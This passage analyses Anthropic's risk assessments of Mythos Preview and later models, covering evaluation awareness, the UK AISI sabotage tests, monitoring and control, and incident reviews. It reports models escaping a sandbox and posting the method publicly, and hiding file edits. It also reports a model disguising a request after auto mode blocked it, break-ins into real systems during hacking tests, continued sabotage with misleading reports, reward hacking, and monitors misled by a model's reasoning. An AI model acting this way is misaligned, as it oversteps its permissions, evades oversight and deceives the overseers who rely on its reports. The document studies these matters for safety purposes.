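### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass the test and misbehave afterwards.

Anthropic's main answer is to use evidence from real work. It describes the records of early internal use as "inherently immune" to the problem, because the model was doing real jobs for employees. It admits that ordinary jobs are less varied and less provocative than a good test, so they may not bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations, and it still needs artificial tests for those.

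Real work was a useful source of evidence about the model, because the most concerning behaviour Anthropic saw in the early trial came from complicated internal jobs, not from its test suite.

"Immune" is too strong, though. Observing the model on real work solves the problem of a model that correctly recognises tests, but not of one that behaves well whenever it thinks people are watching. A new model has good reason to expect attention on its first internal jobs. Here Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that Mythos Preview couldn't sustain such a deception.

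For the artificial tests, Anthropic used a method it calls realism steering. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model related to its awareness of being tested, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Suppressing the patterns had a limited effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

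This evidence is useful because deception and power-seeking matter most to the six pathways. It would be stronger if Anthropic had shown that the method can expose a model that behaves well only in tests, but the company says it has no direct evidence that the method can do this. It also did not use the method in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real software tools and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic believes these tools made some investigations more realistic but did not measure by how much.

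The problem has grown with later models. In November 2026, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the company's automated audit transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The April update did fairly well by that standard, since its steering results address both questions for Mythos Preview.

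Anthropic also tests its audits on models that it has deliberately made misaligned. In the most recent test, the audit failed to detect the misaligned model. In an earlier test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that an audit would probably detect a Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. This conclusion does not cover models that sabotage covertly or rarely, which are harder to detect.

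### The UK study of research sabotage

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, worked with Anthropic to examine one part of the threat directly. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and a later model, Opus 4.7, as well as tests of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

AISI built 297 scenarios in which a model acts as a research agent inside a leading AI company and carries out a whole task without human help. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's own continued operation. An earlier AISI paper, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), calls this last element a "replacement threat" and explains that the model under test may be working to change, improve or monitor either itself or another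 model. If the model sabotaged only the work on itself, that would suggest a motive of self-preservation.

AI graders read the records for signs of sabotage, and people reviewed them. UK AISI found no case in which any of the four models started sabotage unprompted. The graders had flagged a few cases, but the researchers checked these manually and concluded that the graders were wrong. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models had often refused.

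In a second set of tests, AISI started each model partway through an act of sabotage. A separate model generated realistic records of an agent reasoning about sabotage and carrying it out. The researchers cut these records off at various points and gave them to the model under test as its own history on the task. The model could then report and correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage.

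| Model | Sabotage started unprompted | Sabotage actively continued | Continued cases where reasoning and output diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Never | No continued cases |

The last column measures honesty by counting cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, the model continued the sabotage, and its private reasoning acknowledged this while its output presented the work as harmless. The 65% is therefore a share of a small number of bad cases, not of everything Mythos Preview did. UK AISI doesn't know what caused the large difference from the older models.

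Anthropic reports a very similar finding in the April update but attributes it only to "an external partner". When the partner gave the models research records that already contained small acts of undermining, an early version of Mythos Preview actively carried on with them at more than double the rate of Opus 4.6. The partner was very probably AISI, since the design matches and 7% is a little more than twice 3%. The April update gives neither these percentages nor the 65%, arguably the more worrying number.

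The unprompted tests bear most directly on whether a model would try, and their result favours Anthropic. How strongly it does so depends partly on the number of tests. If AISI ran each of the 297 scenarios once and the runs were independent, a model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of them. The tests could easily miss a rate well below 1%, and a low rate might be enough for targeted undermining.

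It also depends on whether the models believed the scenarios. UK AISI found that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. This doesn't show that they noticed the difference without being asked or acted on it, but AISI said it could not rule out that awareness had changed their behaviour. It also cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of situations. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for misbehaviour in simulations across models from six developers and found agents covertly changing code, so a result of zero can depend a good deal on the scenarios.

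The continuation tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic considered its partner's result material but not directly applicable to the six pathways, because the bad behaviour in the model's history had been put there artificially. UK AISI agrees that a model may never meet such a situation in real life, but points out that where several models work on the same research, one could take over a task that another had already begun to sabotage. A company that runs many AI agents on its own research is a likely place for this.

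In Anthropic's terms, the 7% looks like a mild case of context-dependent misalignment, because a history of sabotage in the input sometimes leads the model to commit more. The model did not need a lasting hidden goal for this and may simply have been continuing the pattern in the text. But continued sabotage does the same damage whatever the reason. AISI raises the possibility that models which continue sabotage are also more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship remains unclear.

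The 65% figure shows Mythos Preview presenting bad work as good, which a model would have to do under 2a. But the researchers could measure the discrepancy only because the model wrote about the sabotage in its reasoning, so anyone who read that reasoning would not have been misled by the finished work. This supports Anthropic's view that the model was poor at keeping secrets, and makes it more important that training does not teach later models to leave sabotage out of their reasoning.

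Anthropic mentions another outside result, from a simulated business competition run by Andon Labs. An early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive in it than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs had told the models to maximise profit, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

### How much a clean assessment should count

In August 2026, Alexa Pan challenged the argument as a whole in a post on Redwood Research's blog titled *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly update us against misalignment* ("SOTA" means state of the art). Pan disputes Anthropic's claim that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview if it had been present, which Pan calls the "reliability of the assessment".

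Reliability matters because a passed test is informative only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model is coherently misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the assessment. If the assessment catches 80% of misaligned models, a pass should lower the 5% to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a pass should lower it to about 4%, and nearly all of the remaining confidence was there before anyone ran a test. (These figures are invented.)

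Nobody knows the real detection rate. Anthropic's exercises with deliberately misaligned models are the most direct way to estimate it, but there have been only four, with mixed results, and most of the models in them were less capable than Mythos Preview. A model that became misaligned by accident might also behave quite differently from one trained to be misaligned.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a similar objection to the system card for the earlier Claude 4 models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He kept wondering whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. He strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was a dangerous deceiver, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

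Pan seems similarly relaxed about the present danger. In the post on Redwood Research's blog, Pan appears to argue that current assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors", that is, judging by what people already had reason to believe. That could be true even if misalignment is fairly likely, provided today's models aren't capable enough for it to lead to catastrophe. A commenter on Redwood Research's April post about everyday misalignment went further, agreeing that current AIs were very unlikely to be scheming or to be serious adversaries.

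The critics therefore disagree with Anthropic more about what justifies its conclusion than about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Anthropic can fairly reply that it never relied on audits alone. Its case also includes training checks, the record of earlier models and a good deal of real use, and a misaligned model would have had to get past all of them. But the additional evidence helps only to the extent that each kind would fail for different reasons. A model that was good at hiding its intentions could use the same skill to avoid detection in the audit, the training checks and real use.

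The wording of the April update gives Pan some support. Anthropic writes that, based on its prior belief and its observations of training, it predicted "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not be inclined to attempt any of the six pathways. After adding the audits, the tests of covert ability and the trial at work, it had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt them. The alignment assessment therefore left Anthropic's stated level of confidence unchanged, though the label is coarse and the discovery of the recklessness may have offset some good news from the rest of the assessment.

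## Weighing what the model did: reckless steps taken to finish a task

Anthropic found one pattern of behaviour in Mythos Preview that was relevant to the six pathways. When a technical obstacle blocked a task, the model occasionally ignored its instructions or common sense to get past it, even if the workaround could do damage. It usually did so openly, but in very rare cases early versions tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic loosely calls this behaviour "reckless", meaning that the model appeared to disregard a safety limit that someone had stated or that any sensible person would assume. The company is not making a claim about how the model weighed the risk.

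Staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model inside the company. They learned of the pattern from audits, colleagues' reports and monitoring software. The software detected several of the most important cases.

### What the early versions did

In one test, a simulated user gave the model a sandbox and told it to try to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few approved services, but the model gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher. It had followed its instructions up to that point, but it then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites without being asked. Anthropic notes that the sandbox was separate from the computers holding the model's weights, and that the model did not show it could reach those or any internal system.

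Another researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that was still running but no longer producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that also shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

In two other incidents, the model tried to hide something. In one, it found a way to edit files that it had no permission to change, then took further steps to keep its edits out of the change history. In the other, it tried to start a process with extra privileges and was blocked by Claude Code's auto mode, which checks a model's proposed actions and stops dangerous ones. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Auto mode blocked the second attempt too, so this incident did no damage.

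Anthropic calls the two mass deletions of computing jobs inadvertent. The monitoring software flagged the exchanges in which they happened, but a second filter did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on the most dangerous pathways, and says it would like such cases to reach a researcher.

### How often the model hid what it had done

Anthropic's monitoring found that the model was dishonest about reckless acts, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single responses from the model), which is fewer than 1 in 500,000. The system card gives two other upper limits: 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The three figures are in different units, since a transcript can contain many completions.

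The figure is good evidence that the model did not regularly make clumsy attempts at concealment, but much weaker evidence about skilful concealment, because it includes only what the monitoring noticed. When Anthropic tested the monitoring on seven real internal records chosen for recklessness or security risk, the early monitor flagged six and its replacement flagged five.

The figure also doesn't measure how likely the model was to hide a serious violation after committing one, because in nearly all completions it broke no rule and had nothing to hide. Anthropic describes three cases of concealment in some detail: the two above, and one in which the model obtained an exact answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission must not look too accurate. If those three belong to the "few dozen" significant incidents, and a few dozen means 36, the model hid about 8% of them. This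 estimate is very rough, since it rests on three cases that the company chose to describe, but it is more relevant than 1 in 500,000 to how often the model hides serious violations.

Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher when it is more obvious to the model that it could cover up its actions. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that the early versions knew their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

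### Which versions, and what training followed

All the most severe incidents involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used widely and shared with some outside pilot users. Even these versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but they were more capable and staff gave them more to do, so their rare failures did more damage. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, but Anthropic has not seen it do anything as severe or found a clear case of it covering something up.

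In between, the company changed the training. It added reinforcement-learning environments that tempt the model into four kinds of misbehaviour and penalise it for them:

- giving itself extra permissions;
- destroying things while cleaning up;
- destroying things to get round an obstacle;
- doing more than the task called for.

Some of these environments start with the misbehaviour already in the model's history and train the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making matters worse.

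Anthropic sensibly gave no reward in these environments for finishing the task, so the model had nothing to gain by breaking the rule. Such a reward could have taught it to break the rule where the scoring program wouldn't detect it. Anthropic also avoided copying the workplace situations in which the trouble had arisen, so any improvement in those situations must come from the model applying the lesson more widely.

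Anthropic thinks that a lack of earlier training on such situations was an important cause of the behaviour, and that errors in building the environments may have contributed. The improvement looks real, but the company had little time to confirm it. The first version went into internal use only six weeks before the April update, so staff had observed the final version for less time than that. Anthropic still urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

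### How a reckless act could become a pathway

Although Anthropic found no hidden goal behind the recklessness, it accepts that an extreme case could leave a lasting security weakness or a rogue deployment as a side effect. None of the incidents above went that far, but the posting of the sandbox method probably passes the four tests for a sabotage-like action. The simulated user asked for the escape and the message, but nobody asked for the posting, so the model did that autonomously. Publishing a way round the company's own security is undesirable. The model used access it had gained by tampering with one of Anthropic's systems. Finally, the posts might help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data.

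The added risk was probably tiny, because the pages were hard to find and the company knew what to fix. It was far smaller than the "very large increase" in the chance of disaster that Anthropic set out to assess. The incident is useful mainly because it shows that a model can meet the definition while trying to do well on a test.

### The break-ins of 2026

Later in the year, reckless behaviour by Anthropic's models harmed other organisations. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had searched its test records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search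 of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in bounds, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

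| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
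| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and altered records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its allowance of text |

Mythos Preview was not involved in any of these. A separate incident did involve deliberate internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The findings below do not cover that case.

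In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September, it had decided that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It now identified two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It found that the models had not tried to hide evidence of their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue anything beyond the assigned task.

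These are the company's findings about its own models. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR's separate October review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. The review is therefore not an independent check on what happened in the incidents.

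### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic considered the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. To find out why the model had carried on, researchers edited the session record to change what the model had just seen, then let it continue from there.

When the model was about to decide to upload the package, the researchers added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

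The model could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence by itself, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion for about 1% of them.

Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, and how recent the reminder was also affected the model's behaviour. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

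Mythos 5 did not hide its actions, but it was less frank about them when it expected people to see its answer. In 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, it admitted that it might be doing real harm. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic also found weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

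The company then ran part of its offline monitoring, which reviews records after the event, on the same session. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's long written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. This is a problem for the April assessment, which relied on a scheming model's written reasoning to reveal its scheming.

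### How far the break-ins bear on access inside an organisation

The break-ins differ from the threat in the April update. The victims were outsiders, and the models did not use a trusted position inside their organisations to reach them. Anthropic had told the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

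Some direct evidence also favours Mythos Preview. When Anthropic later scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Most older models scored worse than both.

However, the same disposition could do damage in an ordinary job. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that a model could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. These tasks are much closer to what models do all day inside Anthropic. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56% and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The rates are probably higher than they would be in real work, because few real tasks are impossible to complete within the sandbox, and the models may have correctly suspected that they were in a simulation.

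At Anthropic, the most autonomous work runs either in a sandbox or under auto mode's checks. The company calculated that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and it thinks those rates would have been enough. But auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal hacking exercise. A check that judges actions by whether they look normal for the task will be weakest when the task is unusual.

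The Opus 4.6 incident raises a different concern, because it shows that a serious act could go unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for about seven months. The break-in happened in January 2026, before both the February Risk Report and the April update, and Anthropic discovered it in August. In April, the company had drawn some reassurance from the absence of warning signs in earlier models. That argument was about coherent hidden goals, which the break-in does not indicate, and the model had tried to abandon the task. Anthropic had also acknowledged in April that its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations.

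### Carelessness, or a task that outranks the limits

Some evidence suggests carelessness that training can reduce. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. On the sandbox tasks, Opus 5 tried to cross the boundary in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. After Anthropic gave a half-trained Mythos 5 more practice in respecting boundaries, its biased reasoning fell well below that of the released model.

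Some of the models also tried to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. When researchers offered the internal research model a way to end its task without penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone, so it was not trying to finish no matter what.

Other evidence suggests that the models sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the limits on how to do it. Careless people usually stop when someone points out the danger, but these models often did not. An early version of Mythos Preview agreed that auto mode was right to block it, then tried to get round the block. Mythos 5 kept going after conceding that its target might be real. When researchers gave the internal research model clear proof that it was on the real internet, it left the real systems alone but always went looking for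 simulated ones to attack.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models cross boundaries more than others. When Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule in training, its most common argument, used in 42% of those episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check. Anthropic also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to hack rewards. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

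The second explanation fits Mythos 5 better. A model that has learned to value finishing tasks too highly will behave this way whenever it can't finish one honestly, even if it has no hidden goal. Training created the problem and can evidently reduce it, but the reduction doesn't automatically carry over to the next model. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview and was worse in this respect.

By Anthropic's account, this happened after it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that these environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. The alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released the more usable version. It now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake, and says it will not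 accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

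## Setting the overall risk level and deciding how long it holds

Anthropic combined its estimates of whether Mythos Preview would attempt one of the six pathways and whether an attempt would succeed, reasoning that harm requires both.

### Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

The table applies the rule to two imaginary models, with invented figures. It includes only tasks in which a model has access it could misuse.

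| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with sensitive access | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of a harmful attempt on each task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected attempts | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 5% |
| Expected successful attempts | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The newer model misbehaves half as often on each task but succeeds in doing harm five times as often overall, because staff trust it with more sensitive work and it is better at getting past obstacles. To bring the overall harm figure back to 0.02, the company would have to cut the success rate from 5% to 1%, so maintaining the old safeguards would not be enough. Anthropic compares this to mountaineering, where an experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

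This is how Anthropic could describe Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its riskiest. It added that a much more capable model with the same inclinations would probably get a higher risk rating.

Multiplying two small chances gives a very small one, but the result is misleading if both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic used its tests of covert ability, meaning how well the model can reason and act without detection, in both halves of the assessment. Suppose those tests are right, the chance of an attempt is 1% and the chance of success is 10%. The combined risk is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests are badly wrong, in which case the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance of success is 80%. The combined risk rises to about 0.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the tests are wrong. (These figures are also invented.)

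### What monitoring can and cannot do

Most of Anthropic's monitoring happens after the model has acted. Software scans records of what the model has done and picks out the most worrying, and researchers read about 50 of those a week. This suits harm that people can undo. For example, staff can repeat a forged experiment after the software flags it. But if the model copies its weights to an outside server, finding out the next day may be too late to undo the harm.

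When harm would be irreversible, safeguards need to stop the action before it happens. Anthropic had not tested its sandboxes or auto mode against the six pathways. It expected them to lower the chance of success only slightly, but to make a pathway harder to follow unnoticed.

Anthropic admits that its monitoring covers most but not all of the model's work as an agent, and leaves out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. It also admits that it did not test the whole system from start to finish on records designed to deceive it, or measure how well its staff investigate an incident once they know about it. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses the company already knew about. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these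 weaknesses, because the model did not know about them and could not practise against the monitoring.

After-the-fact monitoring also works better if a misbehaving model misbehaves more than once. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview, if it ever attempted a pathway, would probably do so several times. Its supporting calculation assumes n good opportunities and the same independent chance p of an attempt at each. The chance of exactly one attempt is then n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p is 1/n. Even at that rate it is only about 37% when n is large, which leaves a 63% chance of either no attempt or at least two. (The printed formula omits a "1 −", but the percentages are correct.)

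The calculation does not support the argument, because the 63% includes cases in which the model never tries. With 100 opportunities and a 1% chance of an attempt at each, there is about a 37% chance of no attempt, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. If the model tries at all, it is therefore more likely to try once than more than once, by about 58% to 42%. Repeated attempts become more likely than a single attempt only when the expected number of attempts exceeds about 1.26. Anthropic may still be right about Mythos Preview, whose known recklessness recurred, but it would need evidence about the actual rate of attempts.

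Overall, the company concluded that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of flagrant misconduct for most of the pathways. Sandbagging was the main exception.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic's policy distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic believes the risk is "very low" on both measures.

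The distinction between marginal and full risk matters a great deal for weapons, because a chatbot adds little risk if it gives a would-be poisoner advice that three rival chatbots would also have given. It matters less for sabotage inside a company. If Anthropic's model had not planted a backdoor in Anthropic's code, a rival's model would not have done so in its place, so the marginal risk is close to the full risk that Anthropic's model creates.

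Absolute risk must be larger, because there are several developers. If each of five had an independent 0.2% chance of causing such a harm, again an invented figure, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1%. A label as broad as "very low" might cover both 0.2% and 1%, but Anthropic did not show that it does in the one short paragraph it gave the question. The absolute measure also assumes that other developers take the same precautions as Anthropic. This makes it a useful test of whether a practice would be safe if everyone adopted it, but not an estimate of the industry's actual risk.

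### A verdict without a number

Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it has published only qualitative labels for this threat.

Those labels are hard to place on a scale. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can put these apparently different levels in order but cannot tell whether the April risk was 10% higher than February's or ten times higher.

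It is reasonable for Anthropic to avoid a precise figure, but a wide range would still help. Nobody has a record of past AI sabotage from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate of 0.13% would suggest knowledge that Anthropic doesn't have. But "very low" could describe a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, or one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the difference matters for deciding whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed such a test, partly because it judged its risks to be low.

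The verdict also depends on the model's limited ability, because Anthropic judged the errors in its own processes tolerable only at that level. By mid-July, just over three months later, Anthropic was assessing two newer models, at least one of them more capable.

The August Risk Report disclosed more errors. According to thezvi, Anthropic said it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unrestricted agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These errors suggest that the company's list of known errors in April was incomplete, but they don't prove that it failed to improve, because some may predate April.

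### The corrections of 10 April

On 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so." Three days later, it replaced that sentence and revised a related passage near the end of the document.

| | 7 April | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| What the company has a path to | Keeping risks low | "Significant improvement" |
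| Which problems the path covers | No limit stated | At least the alignment failures found in Mythos Preview |
| Where it sees no fundamental barrier | No limit stated | Current and near-future levels of ability |

These changes substantially weaken the promise made in the first version, though the changelog lists them as clarifications. A company can get much better at handling reckless shortcuts while the total risk rises because its models become more capable or develop some other fault.

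The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had criticised the original sentence because he did not think Anthropic, or anyone else, had an achievable path to keeping risk low if AI advanced as fast as the company expected. He saw no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk that Anthropic imposes below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance. As he understood it, many of the company's employees did not believe in such a path either. He would have preferred Anthropic to say nothing about future risk rather than something inaccurate.

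Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific failures identified in Mythos Preview, and edited the document to say so. That is plausible, but the original sentence was not limited to those failures. Greenblatt's claim about employees is second-hand and hard to check. His main objection concerns the risk that Anthropic will impose over several years if it builds far more powerful AI, so it does not contradict the April rating. He also thought the company would probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe.

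Even the corrected text leaves open what happens if progress on protections is too slow. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. As GovAI points out, these goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

### An outside reviewer's view of the previous verdict

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, is an outside assessment of a similar verdict on Opus 4.6. Anthropic used many of the same arguments for Mythos Preview a month later. METR saw the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions.

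METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with the reasoning, and rated its confidence in the main supporting claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Strength of the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
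| The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited abilities made ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |
| The overall risk was very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

METR doubted the third claim partly because it expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it wanted to know how this evaluation awareness changed their behaviour. It had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. In its own tests of how long a task a model can complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it did not check the two models in exactly the same way.

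METR also questioned the evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff about replacing an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that three of them had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

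These weaknesses affected some pathways more than others. METR thought that Anthropic's arguments about diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and slanted advice to governments relied too heavily on the alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic lowered its rating for lack of propensity on the first two, bringing its position closer to METR's.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in the verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Mythos Preview had been used only internally, for six weeks. This gave Anthropic better access to the evidence, but far fewer people outside the company could observe the model's behaviour.

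METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive information and could veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted to move towards reviews without a general veto. It reworded one minor point during Anthropic's review of its text, and said the missing information did not affect its main conclusions. The process also improved Anthropic's report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic revised it.

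### When the verdict lapses

A safety assessment of one model may not apply to the next, because small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour. In February, Anthropic listed thirteen claims on which its argument depended, each with examples of events that would put it in doubt. If such an event occurred, the company would have to investigate before relying further on the argument, though the event would not by itself mean that the risk was high.

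The table checks four of those events against the evidence on Mythos Preview.

| Event that would put the February argument in doubt | Evidence on Mythos Preview | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model has at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or a gain from pretraining worth a fivefold increase in computing power | Anthropic keeps many training details private, but reported a larger gain in ability than between earlier releases | Probably |
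| Reasoning improves by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace | thezvi put the advance over Opus 4.6 at several release cycles | Almost certainly |
| A newly trained model goes into broad use, including internal use, without a further audit | A 24-hour review came first, and the full assessment appeared six weeks later | Partly |
| A model does nearly all the work in a critical safety or security research function, and no expert routinely reviews it closely | Anthropic says people still review the model's work in every critical part of its research | No, by Anthropic's account |

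The first event concerns a "compute-equivalent" gain, which can come from better methods as well as more chips. A company that doubled its computing power and made its training two and a half times as efficient would reach the fivefold mark. Outsiders can rarely observe either number, so in practice they must rely on the second event, which they can judge roughly from test scores.

The fourth event is the most important of these for the six pathways, because human review is Anthropic's best safeguard against sabotage that looks like an honest error. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. In February, Anthropic specified that experts had to review the work closely enough to spot serious issues sufficiently often. Its assurance in April covers review, validation of important results and automated bug detection, but gives no figures for how often reviewers find serious faults.

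At least one of the February conditions had therefore almost certainly failed by the time Mythos Preview was in use. Anthropic rightly responded by publishing a new assessment, so the list of conditions served its purpose. However, staff were already using the model widely while the company prepared that assessment.

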